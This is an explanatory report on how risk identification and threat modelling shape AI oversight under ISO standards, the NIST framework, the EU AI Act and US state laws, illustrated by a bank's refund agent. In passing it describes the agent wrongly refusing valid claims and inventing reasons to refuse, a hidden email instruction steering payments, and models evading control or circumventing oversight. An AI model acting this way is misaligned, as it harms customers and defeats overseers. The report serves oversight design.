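# Risk identification and threat modelling as inputs to AI oversight

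## Why oversight depends on knowing what can go wrong

Risk identification means finding and describing the ways a system can lead to harm. Threat modelling means setting out who or what might cause harm on purpose, by what route, with what abilities, and what stands in the way. Both support the oversight of AI systems, meaning supervision by people or institutions who can notice a problem and act on it. Somebody has to decide which oversight measures a system gets, such as an approval step, a monitor, a sample review or an inspection, and where to place them.

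Suppose that a bank lets an AI agent decide customers' refund claims, and that an employee must approve every large payment. The employee is careful and stops several payments that are too high. Meanwhile, the agent has begun to refuse valid claims from customers who send photographed receipts. The employee never sees these cases because a refusal produces no payment, so checking payments more carefully will not catch them. The bank needs a different measure, such as reviewing a weekly sample of refusals, and it will set one up only if someone has thought of wrongful refusal as a possible failure. *Risk management* (ISO 31000, 2018) defines an event to include something expected that does not happen. A refund that never arrives is such an event, and a list of possible failures that includes only wrong payments will miss it.

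### Hazards, threats and risk

A hazard is a source of potential harm, or a state of the system that can lead to harm. A failure mode is a specific way in which one part or function can fail, as when the agent misreads the date on a photographed receipt. A threat is a possible harmful action by someone or something that pursues an aim by working against the system or through it, such as a fraudster sending forged receipts. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) similarly treats threat modelling as the branch of risk modelling that usually assumes an adversary who intends the harm. A risk scenario is an ordered chain of events from a hazard or threat to a harm. For example, the agent misreads the date and refuses the claim, and the customer gives up and goes without the money.

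Risk adds likelihood and severity to the idea of a hazard. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, illustrate the difference with an ocean crossing. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small aboard the liner Queen Elizabeth, because the liner is a safeguard. They write risk as hazard divided by safeguards, so adding safeguards reduces the risk but never brings it to zero. Much of what an overseer contributes is awareness, which Kaplan and Garrick also count as a safeguard, since a driver who knows about the hole around the corner runs less risk than one who does not.

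To analyse a risk, on their account, is to answer three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each set of answers gives a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and a measure of its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of these triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick object to the common formula "probability times consequence" because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. For example, one failure might cost customers £10 every day, while another has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of costing them £100,000. The product is £10 a day in both cases. A sample review will probably find the daily failure before long. The rare one may never appear in a sample before it does its damage, so it calls for a check that acts before money is transferred. An overseer who knows only the product cannot tell which measure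 to use.

Analysts have to ask what can happen before they ask how likely it is or what its consequences would be, because every probability and consequence belongs to a scenario. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, advises starting with a very clear description of the scenario in which everything goes as planned. For refunds, that might be "a valid claim arrives and the bank pays it". Anyone who asks how that sentence could be false will soon think of wrongful refusal.

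### The sequence of ISO 31000

ISO's standard arranges the work in steps, each of which supplies something that the next one needs.

| Step | Work | What it hands on |
|---|---|---|
| Scope, context and criteria | Decide which system, uses and people the analysis covers, and how much risk is tolerable | A boundary, and acceptance criteria: rules, set in advance, for how much risk is tolerable |
| Identification | Find and describe sources of risk, events, causes and consequences, including those outside the organisation's control | Described scenarios, usually in a risk register, the maintained record of risks |
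| Analysis | Work out likelihood, severity and the effectiveness of existing safeguards | An estimate for each scenario, with a statement of confidence |
| Evaluation | Compare the estimates with the criteria | A decision to do nothing more, keep existing controls, consider treatment, study the risk further or reconsider the objective |
| Treatment | Choose measures, carry them out and check that they work | A changed system, and the residual risk that remains |
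| Monitoring and review | Gather results at every stage | Corrections to any earlier step |

The criteria come first because a manager who has already seen the estimate can pick a limit that it meets. ISO allows an organisation to amend its criteria later, so an outsider needs to know when and why they changed in order to trust them.

New oversight measures mostly enter at the treatment step, three steps after identification. A scenario that nobody identified therefore gets no estimate, no decision and no measure of its own. Only monitoring and review can still catch it, often after the harm has begun. O'Reilly's textbook chapter *The risk analysis process* includes a saying among risk analysts, "what you have not identified, you cannot deal with". It also warns that analysts who have assessed similar systems before often copy the old list of hazards and so overlook whatever is peculiar to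 the new system.

ISO 31000 is a set of voluntary guidelines, and organisations cannot get certified for following them. ISO confirmed the 2018 edition in 2023, and an ISO committee is now drafting a third edition. NIST, the US standards agency, divides similar work for AI into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage.

### Whose harm counts

ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect can be good or bad. Which it is depends on whose objectives are considered. If the bank's objective is to spend less on refunds, the wrongful refusals count as a good effect.

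*Safety aspects* (2014), known as ISO/IEC Guide 51, defines risk differently, as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission wrote it for people who draft safety standards. Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Gains to the organisation are not part of the definition, so they cannot offset harm. This makes Guide 51 the better starting point for oversight that protects outsiders, such as customers, patients or bystanders. Touzet and colleagues prefer it for the same reason, since ISO 31000 mainly concerns an organisation's risks, while the risks of advanced AI extend to society. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) keeps the steps of ISO 31000 and gives Guide 51 priority for the content, which loses little from either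 standard.

ISO 31000 tells organisations to consider their obligations and the views of stakeholders when they set criteria, but it leaves the protection of outsiders to the organisation's choice of objectives. A bank, for example, may choose to make fair treatment of customers one of its objectives. Guide 51's list of harms does not plainly include lost money, unfair treatment or a violated right, so anyone who applies it to a refund system has to widen the list.

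The European Commission's *Article 3*, which sets out the definitions in the EU's AI Act, includes the safety formula for risk almost word for word. This fits the legal scholar Smuha's description of the Act, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, as product safety legislation at heart. Article 3 does not define harm, however, and its definition of a serious incident covers breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights as well as death, injury and damage to property.

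### Three overseers

The operator of a running system watches it from day to day and has minutes or hours to act. (The AI Act uses "operator" more broadly, to include importers and distributors among others; its nearest term for an organisation that uses a system is "deployer".) An operator needs a short list of the failures that could appear during a shift, with the sign of each and the action to take, rather than a forty-page analysis. In the refund case, one sign might be a jump in the refusal rate for claims with photographed receipts.

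The developer's internal reviewers decide whether a system is ready for release and whether a change to it is acceptable. They have more time than an operator, and they need the complete scenarios, the evidence that each safeguard works and an account of the residual risk. They also need to know how the analysts identified the risks. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that a risk register record the scope and assumptions of the search, the methods used and the changes from version to version. If the register shows that the analysts considered only payments, a reviewer can ask about refusals, which is hard to do with only a list of risks. ISO makes top management accountable for managing risk and oversight bodies accountable for overseeing how management does it.

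A regulator compares many organisations from the outside, so it needs results in a common form. Touzet and colleagues sketch a division of work in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and the regulator compares the results with thresholds it has already set. The results therefore have to state harms and their likelihood. A model's score on a test of dangerous abilities is only an input to such an analysis, because it leaves out who would use the ability, against whom and with what success. According to a note in the *Risk Lexicon* from OPSS, the UK's product safety regulator, some regulators use the likelihood of non-compliance as a stand-in for the likelihood of a hazard. This works only if the rule addresses the hazard. For example, a bank could comply perfectly with a rule that people must approve large payments and still refuse valid claims.

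These overseers may look at the same system and disagree about its risk even if they all reason well. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of a man in Los Angeles who had a rattlesnake in his mailbox. Before he found out, he would have said it was safe to reach inside, but the people who had put the snake there knew it was not. Risk in Kaplan and Garrick's sense depends on what the observer knows. If a developer gives an operator or a regulator a risk estimate without its assumptions, the estimate is therefore hard to use, because the recipient cannot tell which hazards the developer looked for.

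### The argument from limited attention

Oversight depends on risk identification for two reasons. First, reviewers have limited attention. As an illustration, if a refund agent decides 10,000 claims a day and a reviewer needs four minutes to check each one, the reviewer can check 120 claims in an eight-hour day, or 1.2 per cent. Second, each oversight measure detects only some failures. Requiring approval for large payments exposes overpayment, and checking a sample of refusals exposes wrongful refusal, but neither will reveal that someone is copying customers' data out of the system.

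Overseers must therefore choose where to look, and that choice depends on some view of what could go wrong. The bank that assigned its reviewer to large payments had such a view, whether or not anyone wrote it down. A written list of possible failures lets other people see what is missing from it, which in the bank's case was wrongful refusal.

Random sampling helps with this because it favours no failure over another, but it can take a long time to find a rare one. If the agent makes one disastrous decision a day among its 10,000, a daily random sample of 120 has a 1.2 per cent chance of including it, and the reviewer will wait about 83 days on average to see one. The reviewer must also be able to recognise the failure. If the file shows only the agent's summary, "receipt out of date", a refusal looks correct to anyone who has no reason to open the photograph.

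Automated monitors are a stronger objection to the argument, since software can read all 10,000 decisions. This weakens the premise about attention, though people still have to find time for the cases the monitor flags. The other premise still holds, because someone has to decide what data the monitor receives and what it should flag.

The argument supports only the claim that a choice of oversight measures can be no better than the understanding of possible failures it is based on. It does not require a complete list of those failures.

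### What general safeguards cover

The most serious objection to the argument is that some safeguards seem to need no list of what can go wrong. Under the principle of least privilege, engineers give a system only the access its task requires. Logging records what the system did, and a stop button lets a person halt it. A cap on the refund agent's payments holds whether an excessive payment comes from a software bug, a forged receipt or an instruction an attacker hid in an email, and nobody had to foresee any of these causes.

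The order of priority in ISO/IEC Guide 51 supports the objection. The guide ranks inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users third, because protection built into the design is likely to last, while guards can fail and users may ignore instructions. By that reasoning, removing a dangerous power from a system is better than monitoring how the system uses it.

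Much of this is right, and a bank with little time for analysis would do well to start with such safeguards, but each has limits. Least privilege only prevents harm that requires a power the system lacks. The refund agent must be able to refuse invalid claims, so it could still refuse valid ones. The engineer who set the payment cap also had a particular failure in mind, even if they didn't need to know what would cause it.

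Logging is valuable after an incident because it can preserve evidence of failures that nobody foresaw. But it helps only if the log records the relevant information and someone reads it with a question in mind. If a log records each refusal but not the receipt, a reviewer can't tell from it that the refusal was wrong.

A stop button is useful only after somebody has noticed a problem, so it depends on other measures to detect one. ISO/IEC mention emergency stop equipment only among complementary measures, which designers might have to add to the rest. Stopping the agent can also do harm, because customers with valid claims wait for their money while it is off. In ISO 31000, ISO cautions more generally that treating a risk can introduce new ones.

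Kaplan and Garrick responded to a similar criticism of the Reactor Safety Study, a US analysis of accidents at nuclear power plants. The critic argued that no analysis deserves trust, because the possible scenarios are infinite and any analysis is finite. They agreed that no list could be complete but rejected the conclusion, because whatever replaced the reactors would have unlisted scenarios too. Returning refund claims to human clerks would likewise leave some scenarios unlisted. They proposed adding a category called "other" to the list and estimating its probability as for the rest. General safeguards mainly defend against this category, but they do not eliminate it. ISO's *Risk management* (2009), the edition before the current one, includes a note to its definition of residual risk stating that it can contain unidentified risk.

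Kaplan and Garrick say we always have one piece of evidence about the "other" category, which is that nothing in it has happened yet, or it would already be on the list. This is reasonable for a reactor, since a serious accident is hard to overlook. With an AI system, the evidence is only as good as somebody's ability to notice an unlisted failure. The employee who approves large refunds could truthfully report six months without a surprise even if the agent had refused valid claims every day.

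## What standards and laws require

Standards bodies and legislators tell organisations that build or use AI to look for risks. Some of their instructions are voluntary and others are law. The instructions differ in how closely they tie oversight measures to the risks an organisation has found, and in whether anyone outside the organisation checks how well it searched for them.

### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

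NIST released version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, after Congress called for one in a 2020 law. According to NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the framework is voluntary and suits any sector and any use. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) sets out four functions, divided into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes an outcome that the organisation should bring about, but leaves open how to do it.

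Govern covers the whole organisation, including its policies, division of responsibility, staff training and inventory of AI systems. Map covers one system in its setting and is where people identify risks. Measure covers testing and tracking those risks. In Manage, the organisation decides whether to go ahead with the system, and whether to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept each important risk. Map covers the scope and risk identification steps of ISO 31000 and begins the analysis step, since it includes an estimate of likelihood.

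Measure depends heavily on Map. Eight of its thirteen subcategories on testing, including those on safety, security, privacy and fairness, refer back to what the organisation identified in Map. If the bank's staff never mapped wrongful refusal, they have no reason to build a test for it. But NIST also says organisations should track unanticipated risks, follow a procedure when a previously unknown risk comes to light, and give users and affected communities a way to report problems and appeal against outcomes. Appeals could reveal the refund agent's wrongful refusals before any analyst thought of them, if customers know they can appeal and someone looks for patterns in the appeals.

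### The five categories of Map

Under Map 1, the organisation documents the system's context, including its purpose, its users and their expectations, the applicable laws, the settings in which it will run and the assumptions behind all of this. It also documents its risk tolerance, much as ISO 31000 puts risk criteria first. The bank would write down that customers may send photographed receipts, and it might decide to tolerate at most one wrongful refusal per 1,000 valid claims (an illustrative figure). Map 1 also says that people from several disciplines should take part in this work, including some who know the field and its users. A former refunds clerk may know that photographed receipts are often creased or badly lit, while a software engineer might not.

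In Map 2 the organisation categorises the system. It defines the tasks and methods, such as a classifier that sorts claims or a generative model that writes replies, and documents the limits of the system's knowledge. It also considers whether its tests are sound, including whether the test data represent real cases and whether each test measures what it should. If the bank tested its agent only on typed receipts, a high score would be little evidence of how well it handles photographs.

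Under Map 3, the organisation compares the system's abilities, goals, benefits and costs with suitable benchmarks. The costs include non-monetary ones, such as the hours a customer spends disputing a refusal. The organisation then specifies the scope of use based on what the system can do. The bank might restrict the agent to claims below £200 (again illustrative), or send every photographed receipt to a clerk. Map 3 also contains the subcategories on operators' skills and on human oversight.

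Map 4 extends the search for risks to every component, including third-party software and data. The organisation has to identify the risks of each component, including legal ones, and the controls it has over each. For example, if the refund agent relies on a supplier's program to read receipts, an update to that program could change how it reads dates and create a new failure mode, even though the bank hasn't changed its own system.

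Finally, in Map 5, the organisation documents the likelihood and magnitude of each impact it has identified on individuals, groups and society, using evidence such as past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders. It also arranges regular contact with people who can report unanticipated effects. For the bank, these people would include customers whose claims the agent refused, as well as those whose claims it paid.

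NIST expects an organisation to know enough after mapping to make an initial decision about whether to design, develop or deploy the system. The organisation can therefore conclude that no available oversight would make the system acceptable.

### Oversight as an output of mapping

Three of Map's subcategories cover most of an oversight plan. Under Map 2.2, the organisation documents the system's knowledge limits and how people may use and oversee its output, in enough detail to help them make decisions. Map 3.4 covers operators' proficiency with the system, including whether they understand how far to trust it. Under Map 3.5, the most direct of the three, the organisation defines, assesses and documents its processes for human oversight. A policy stating that "a human remains in the loop" is therefore not enough, because someone must also assess whether the process works.

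Two subcategories elsewhere in the framework support these. Govern 3.2 covers policies that define who is responsible for oversight and how people and AI systems share the work. Manage 2.4 covers how to override or switch off a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use, and who is responsible for doing so. The bank's employee who approves large payments might have the authority to reject each one but not to stop the agent.

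However, Map 3.5 ties oversight processes to the organisation's own policies under Govern and does not require them to match the impacts in Map 5. A team that worked through the list in numbered order could settle its oversight before estimating any impacts. NIST warns that the subcategories are neither a checklist nor necessarily in sequence, and recommends going back and forth between them. A careful team will therefore return to Map 3.5 after finishing Map 5, but it has to recognise the need to do so itself.

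### What the framework leaves to its users

The NIST framework includes no technique for finding failures, so users must choose one and judge whether it suits their system. The framework also "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so users decide how much risk to accept. They may apply some or all of its categories.

Suppose two banks run the same refund agent. One defines its oversight process as approving large payments. The other has studied how claims fail, and also reviews a weekly sample of refusals. Both can truthfully report that they have completed the subcategory by defining, assessing and documenting human oversight, so an outsider who wants to know which bank is better protected must read their lists of scenarios and the reasoning behind them.

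This freedom lets a small firm with a simple system do less than a hospital with a diagnostic one. It also lets each organisation choose a method that suits its system, since one that works for a refund agent may be useless for a robot. Even a fixed limit on errors would be hard to write. NIST points out that a system meant to replace human work needs a human baseline for comparison, and that AI systems do different tasks from people and do them differently. To judge whether one wrongful refusal in 1,000 is too many, it would help the bank to know how often its clerks refused valid claims.

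The main weakness is the lack of an outside check. The Core encourages organisations to involve independent assessors or internal experts who did not build the system, but NIST does not inspect anyone. Unless a contract, regulator or statute requires a thorough search for risks, the organisations that most need one can skip it.

### The Generative AI Profile

NIST adapts the framework through profiles. A profile applies the functions and subcategories to a specific setting, application or technology, according to the introduction reprinted in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance*. In July 2024, NIST published a profile for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. It covers twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse.

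| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Confabulation | False content that a system presents with confidence |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Easier production of such content, and more exposure to it |
| Data privacy | Leaks or unauthorised use of personal data |
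| Environmental impacts | Damage from the energy and other resources that computing consumes |
| Harmful bias and homogenisation | Worse results for some groups, and outputs that become too uniform |
| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance, unwarranted distrust or emotional attachment among people who deal with the system |
| Information integrity | Easier production of false or misleading content on a large scale |
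| Information security | Help for cyberattackers, and new ways to attack the AI system itself |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works, or exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual images of children, and intimate images of adults without their consent |
| Value chain and component integration | Suppliers' components that the user cannot properly trace or check |

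The profile's descriptions are more specific than these labels. On weapons, for example, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024) reports NIST's view that much of the information is already public. The concern is that language models could help people without scientific training to analyse and combine it. Specialised chemical and biological design tools are another source of risk. An overseer who knew only the label might check whether a model reveals secret information and overlook the help it gives with public material.

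According to the website AgentCertified, the profile contains more than 200 suggested actions, all voluntary. Each belongs to one of the four functions, so a user can move from a listed risk to actions that might reduce it.

The list is a useful prompt, but it mixes different kinds of entries. Environmental damage is a consequence, while a component that nobody can trace is a cause. No entry describes a scenario from beginning to end. Wrongful refusal is not listed by name, so an analyst would have to reach it through confabulation (the agent invents a reason to refuse), bias (the agent reads some customers' documents less well) or a supplier's component. The entry on human-AI configuration also matters for oversight, because a reviewer who has seen the agent make a thousand correct decisions may approve the next one without reading it. The risk analysis should include such reasons an oversight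 measure can fail.

### Critical infrastructure and the coming revision

NIST is at an early stage of developing a profile for critical infrastructure, such as power and water, which Sheh and Stanley (2026) announced in *Concept Note* in April 2026. They plan for it to cover predictable behaviour, safe failure, and "graceful degradation", in which a system loses performance gradually instead of collapsing. One of their examples is an optimisation system that degrades in this way while alerting human supervisors to take further measures. To design such an alert, engineers must first establish which conditions make the system unreliable and how much time the supervisors will have to respond.

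The note contains no list of risks and no method. Sheh and Stanley invite operators to describe their uses of AI, their governance problems and the gaps in existing guidance. NIST's accompanying web page, *Concept Note*, invites them to join a community that will comment on the work. Operators of old or widely scattered equipment have good reason to take part, since the profile is meant to fit their circumstances.

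NIST is also revising the framework itself. Its main page on the subject, *AI Risk Management Framework*, carried a notice of the revision in June 2026. In August NIST still described the new version as in progress, so version 1.0 remained the reference text. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

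These edits could affect oversight because Govern 3.2, which covers responsibility for overseeing AI systems, is in a category whose heading concerns workforce diversity, equity and inclusion. If NIST deletes the whole category, it will have to move that subcategory elsewhere or lose it. Removing the references also does not change the risks, so an organisation whose system could spread false information still needs to analyse that possibility.

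On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, across US federal agencies (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. NIST began to update its wording within a day and now runs an "SI Program", though the contact address for the framework still uses the old name. In most other writing, superintelligence means an AI far more capable than people, but federal documents now use SI for ordinary systems as well. For example, the bank regulator OCC (2026) uses the term in a framework for examiners that covers credit decisions and customer service.

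### ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001

Two international standards from 2023 cover similar topics. One of them, ISO/IEC 23894, is guidance that adapts ISO 31000 to AI. It keeps the same sequence of steps and adds material on AI, such as common sources of risk and when they arise in a system's life. As with ISO 31000, organisations cannot be certified against it, and it defines risk in terms of the organisation's objectives.

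ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, roles and procedures through which an organisation directs its work with AI. The organisation must assess and treat its AI risks, compare its controls with a reference list and explain any omissions. It must also assess how its AI systems affect individuals, groups and societies. An accredited body can audit the organisation against these requirements and issue a certificate.

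A certificate shows that the organisation runs such a process. It is weaker evidence about any single system because the organisation chooses its own method for finding risks and sets its own criteria. The auditor might confirm that the bank reviews its risk register every quarter even if wrongful refusal has never appeared in it. Ziosi and colleagues add that both standards mainly address narrow AI, meaning systems built for a limited task. A general-purpose model has no single intended use for an analyst to start from.

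### Articles 9 and 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to identify the risks those systems pose. A provider is anyone who develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under their own name. High-risk systems include safety components of certain products and systems for listed purposes such as hiring, border control and assessing creditworthiness. A bank's credit-scoring system would normally be high-risk, but a refund agent probably would not, so the bank could deploy one without any of the duties below.

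Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs through the whole life of the AI system. The provider must:

- identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended;
- estimate and evaluate the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse;
- evaluate further risks that appear in data from monitoring after the release;
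- adopt targeted measures against the risks it has identified.

Foreseeable misuse means use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For example, a recruiter might use a tool meant for sorting job applications to decide which employees to dismiss. The article mentions misuse only at the second step, so the provider has to infer that its search for risks must include misuse. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically and that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature.

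Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. The provider must reduce the remaining risk to a level it judges acceptable, and must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it defined beforehand. The Act gives no figure for acceptable risk. Its order of priority for risk-reduction measures closely follows ISO/IEC Guide 51, starting with design, and adds training, where appropriate, for the organisations that will use the system.

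Article 14 of the EU AI Act connects risk analysis to oversight more firmly than NIST's Map 3.5 does. Oversight measures must be commensurate with the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. Their purpose is to prevent or minimise risks, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The provider must identify the measures before release and build them into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

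The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, the Act requires at least two competent people to separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. For other systems, the provider has to work out from its own analysis what "commensurate" means.

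For most of the listed purposes, the provider checks its own compliance before release without needing outside approval. National authorities can demand the documentation and investigate afterwards. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Public bodies, and banks that score people's credit, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use and describe how they will carry out human oversight.

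None of these duties applies yet. An amendment in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for AI used for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

Missing standards are a major reason for the delay. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for detailed standards, including one on risk management, now being drafted as prEN 18228. They missed the original deadline of spring 2025, and the risk management text was still a draft at the end of that year. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. Until such a standard exists, providers must interpret "reasonably foreseeable"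 and "acceptable" for themselves. ISO/IEC 23894 is a doubtful substitute, because Article 9 concerns harm to people, while the ISO standard starts from the organisation's objectives.

### The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Providers of the most capable ones must assess and mitigate systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights. The Act presumes a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. In July 2025, the Commission published a Code of Practice that providers can sign to show they comply. Its safety and security chapter contains the most detailed procedure of any text discussed here.

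A signatory begins by identifying risks. It must always consider four specified risks: loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It must also search for others, using what it knows about the model, similar models and past incidents. Together, these requirements prevent a developer from ignoring the familiar dangers or considering only those.

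For each identified risk, the signatory then develops scenarios of how the model could lead to harm and uses them to guide its analysis. It collects information that does not depend on the model, such as forecasts, incident data and interviews with experts. It also tests the model. These tests may include red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, and studies of how much the model helps people with a dangerous task. The signatory models the risk and estimates the probability and severity of harm, in numbers or in words.

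The signatory must then decide whether the risk is acceptable. Before it has the results, it must define measurable risk tiers, based at least on what the model can do, and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. For risks other than the four specified, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. It must allow a safety margin for errors in its estimates and for safeguards that may fail. If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory must add safeguards and assess the model again, or restrict, delay or withdraw it.

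The signatory reports the analysis and its reasons to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In many cases it must also bring in independent evaluators. Inside the company, it must assign responsibility for managing systemic risks, overseeing that work and giving independent assurance about it. The developer's internal reviewers therefore have a defined role, and they have scenarios and estimates to question.

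The Code still leaves important choices to the developer. It requires state-of-the-art risk modelling without naming a technique, and it lets each developer define its own tiers. Two developers with equally capable models could therefore reach different decisions, and the AI Office would have to compare their reasoning case by case. Touzet and colleagues' proposal would go further by having the regulator set the thresholds. Signing the Code is also voluntary. Meta declined in 2025, but the duties in the Act still bind it.

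### California, New York and Illinois

In the United States, the binding duties on developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) come from states. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing these models in August 2026 but had not published the text by 10 September (CBS News, 2026), so outsiders could not yet tell which risks the tests were meant to find.

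California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. The refund agent's wrongful refusals are far outside this definition, however many customers they affect.

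Each large developer must publish a framework and follow it. Among other things, the framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assesses whether a model has reached them. It must also describe how the developer chooses safeguards from the results, uses outside assessors, and takes national and international standards into account. The requirement on standards gives voluntary texts such as NIST's some legal weight. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

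The law also covers models that a developer uses only internally. The framework must address the risk that such a model circumvents oversight mechanisms, and the developer must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of internal use. A risk analysis that begins at release would miss earlier harm from internal use.

SB 53 does not prescribe a method or an acceptable level of risk, and no official has to approve a framework. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if a developer fails to publish or follow its framework. This makes a developer's own promises enforceable, but it may also lead cautious lawyers to advise developers to promise little. Publication partly counters this, because researchers and journalists can compare companies' thresholds.

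New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Lawmakers amended the act to bring it close to California's law and created an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee it.

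Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. If auditors check only whether a developer followed its framework, they could give a clean report on a framework that omits a serious risk. They might find the omission if they also examine how the developer searched for risks.

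### The requirements compared

| Text | Who must identify risks | Method | Who checks | What oversight follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Any organisation that chooses to use it | User's choice, within the outcomes of Map | Nobody, unless a law or contract provides for it | Documented human oversight processes that accord with the organisation's policies |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Any organisation that chooses to use it | The steps of ISO 31000, adapted to AI | Nobody | Whatever treatment the organisation selects |
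| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that adopt it or seek a certificate | Organisation's own method, plus an assessment of effects on people and society | A certification body, if the organisation seeks a certificate | Controls that the organisation selects and justifies |
| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 14 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Providers of high-risk systems | Known and foreseeable risks, including foreseeable misuse; no set technique | Mostly the provider before release; national authorities afterwards | Human oversight commensurate with risk, autonomy and context |
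| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Four specified risks and an open search, then scenarios, tests, modelling and estimates | The AI Office, and in many cases independent evaluators | Safeguards, internal oversight roles, and limits on release if risk is unacceptable |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Developer's own published thresholds and assessments | The attorney general enforces; the Office of Emergency Services receives summaries | Safeguards and internal governance that the developer has published |
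| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Developer's own published framework | An office within the state's financial regulator | Measures in the developer's framework |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Developer's own framework | Independent auditors every year from 2028 | Measures in the developer's framework, plus the annual audit |

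## Describing the system and finding its failure modes

Analysts have to agree on what a system is before they can find out how it might fail. A good description covers the system's boundary, intended use, foreseeable misuse, tools and permissions, as well as the people it affects and the suppliers it depends on. If the description omits part of the system, the analysis will probably miss that part's failures.

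### The refund agent

The bank's refund agent handles 10,000 claims a month (all figures here are illustrative) from customers who want money back, for instance because a shop charged them twice. The agent reads each customer's message and attachments, such as photographs of receipts, and looks up the payment in the bank's records. It then pays the claim, refuses it or asks for more evidence. It can pay up to €500 by itself. For a larger sum, it writes a summary, recommends an amount and passes the claim to an employee, the approver, who accepts or rejects the payment.

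The agent's permissions limit the harm it can do. It can read a claimant's payments for the past year, send messages to the claimant and order payments from the refunds account, but it can't change anyone's address or account number. If it paid €500 on every claim, €5 million would leave the bank in a month without anyone approving a payment. Nobody expects this, but the bank should know it has given the agent the power to do it.

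The agent's intended use is to settle honest claims under the bank's refund rules. Some misuse is easy to foresee. Customers will send altered receipts, claim twice for the same purchase, or split a €900 claim into two of €450 so that no employee sees it. Others will ask the agent for advice about their debts because it answers.

The system also affects people other than claimants. A customer who can't photograph a receipt may never make a claim, a shop may lose money when the bank reverses a payment, and a receipt may show the name of someone who has no dealings with the bank. Such lists can get long. Ziosi and colleagues cite a standard from the engineers' association IEEE whose list of those affected by self-driving cars includes pedestrians, parking enforcers, taxi unions and disability advocates.

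Other firms built most of the system. One supplies the general-purpose language model, and another supplies the program that turns photographed receipts into text. The bank wrote the refund rules and the instructions to the model, and designed the approver's screen. For each supplied part, the description should record the version in use and how the bank will learn of a change.

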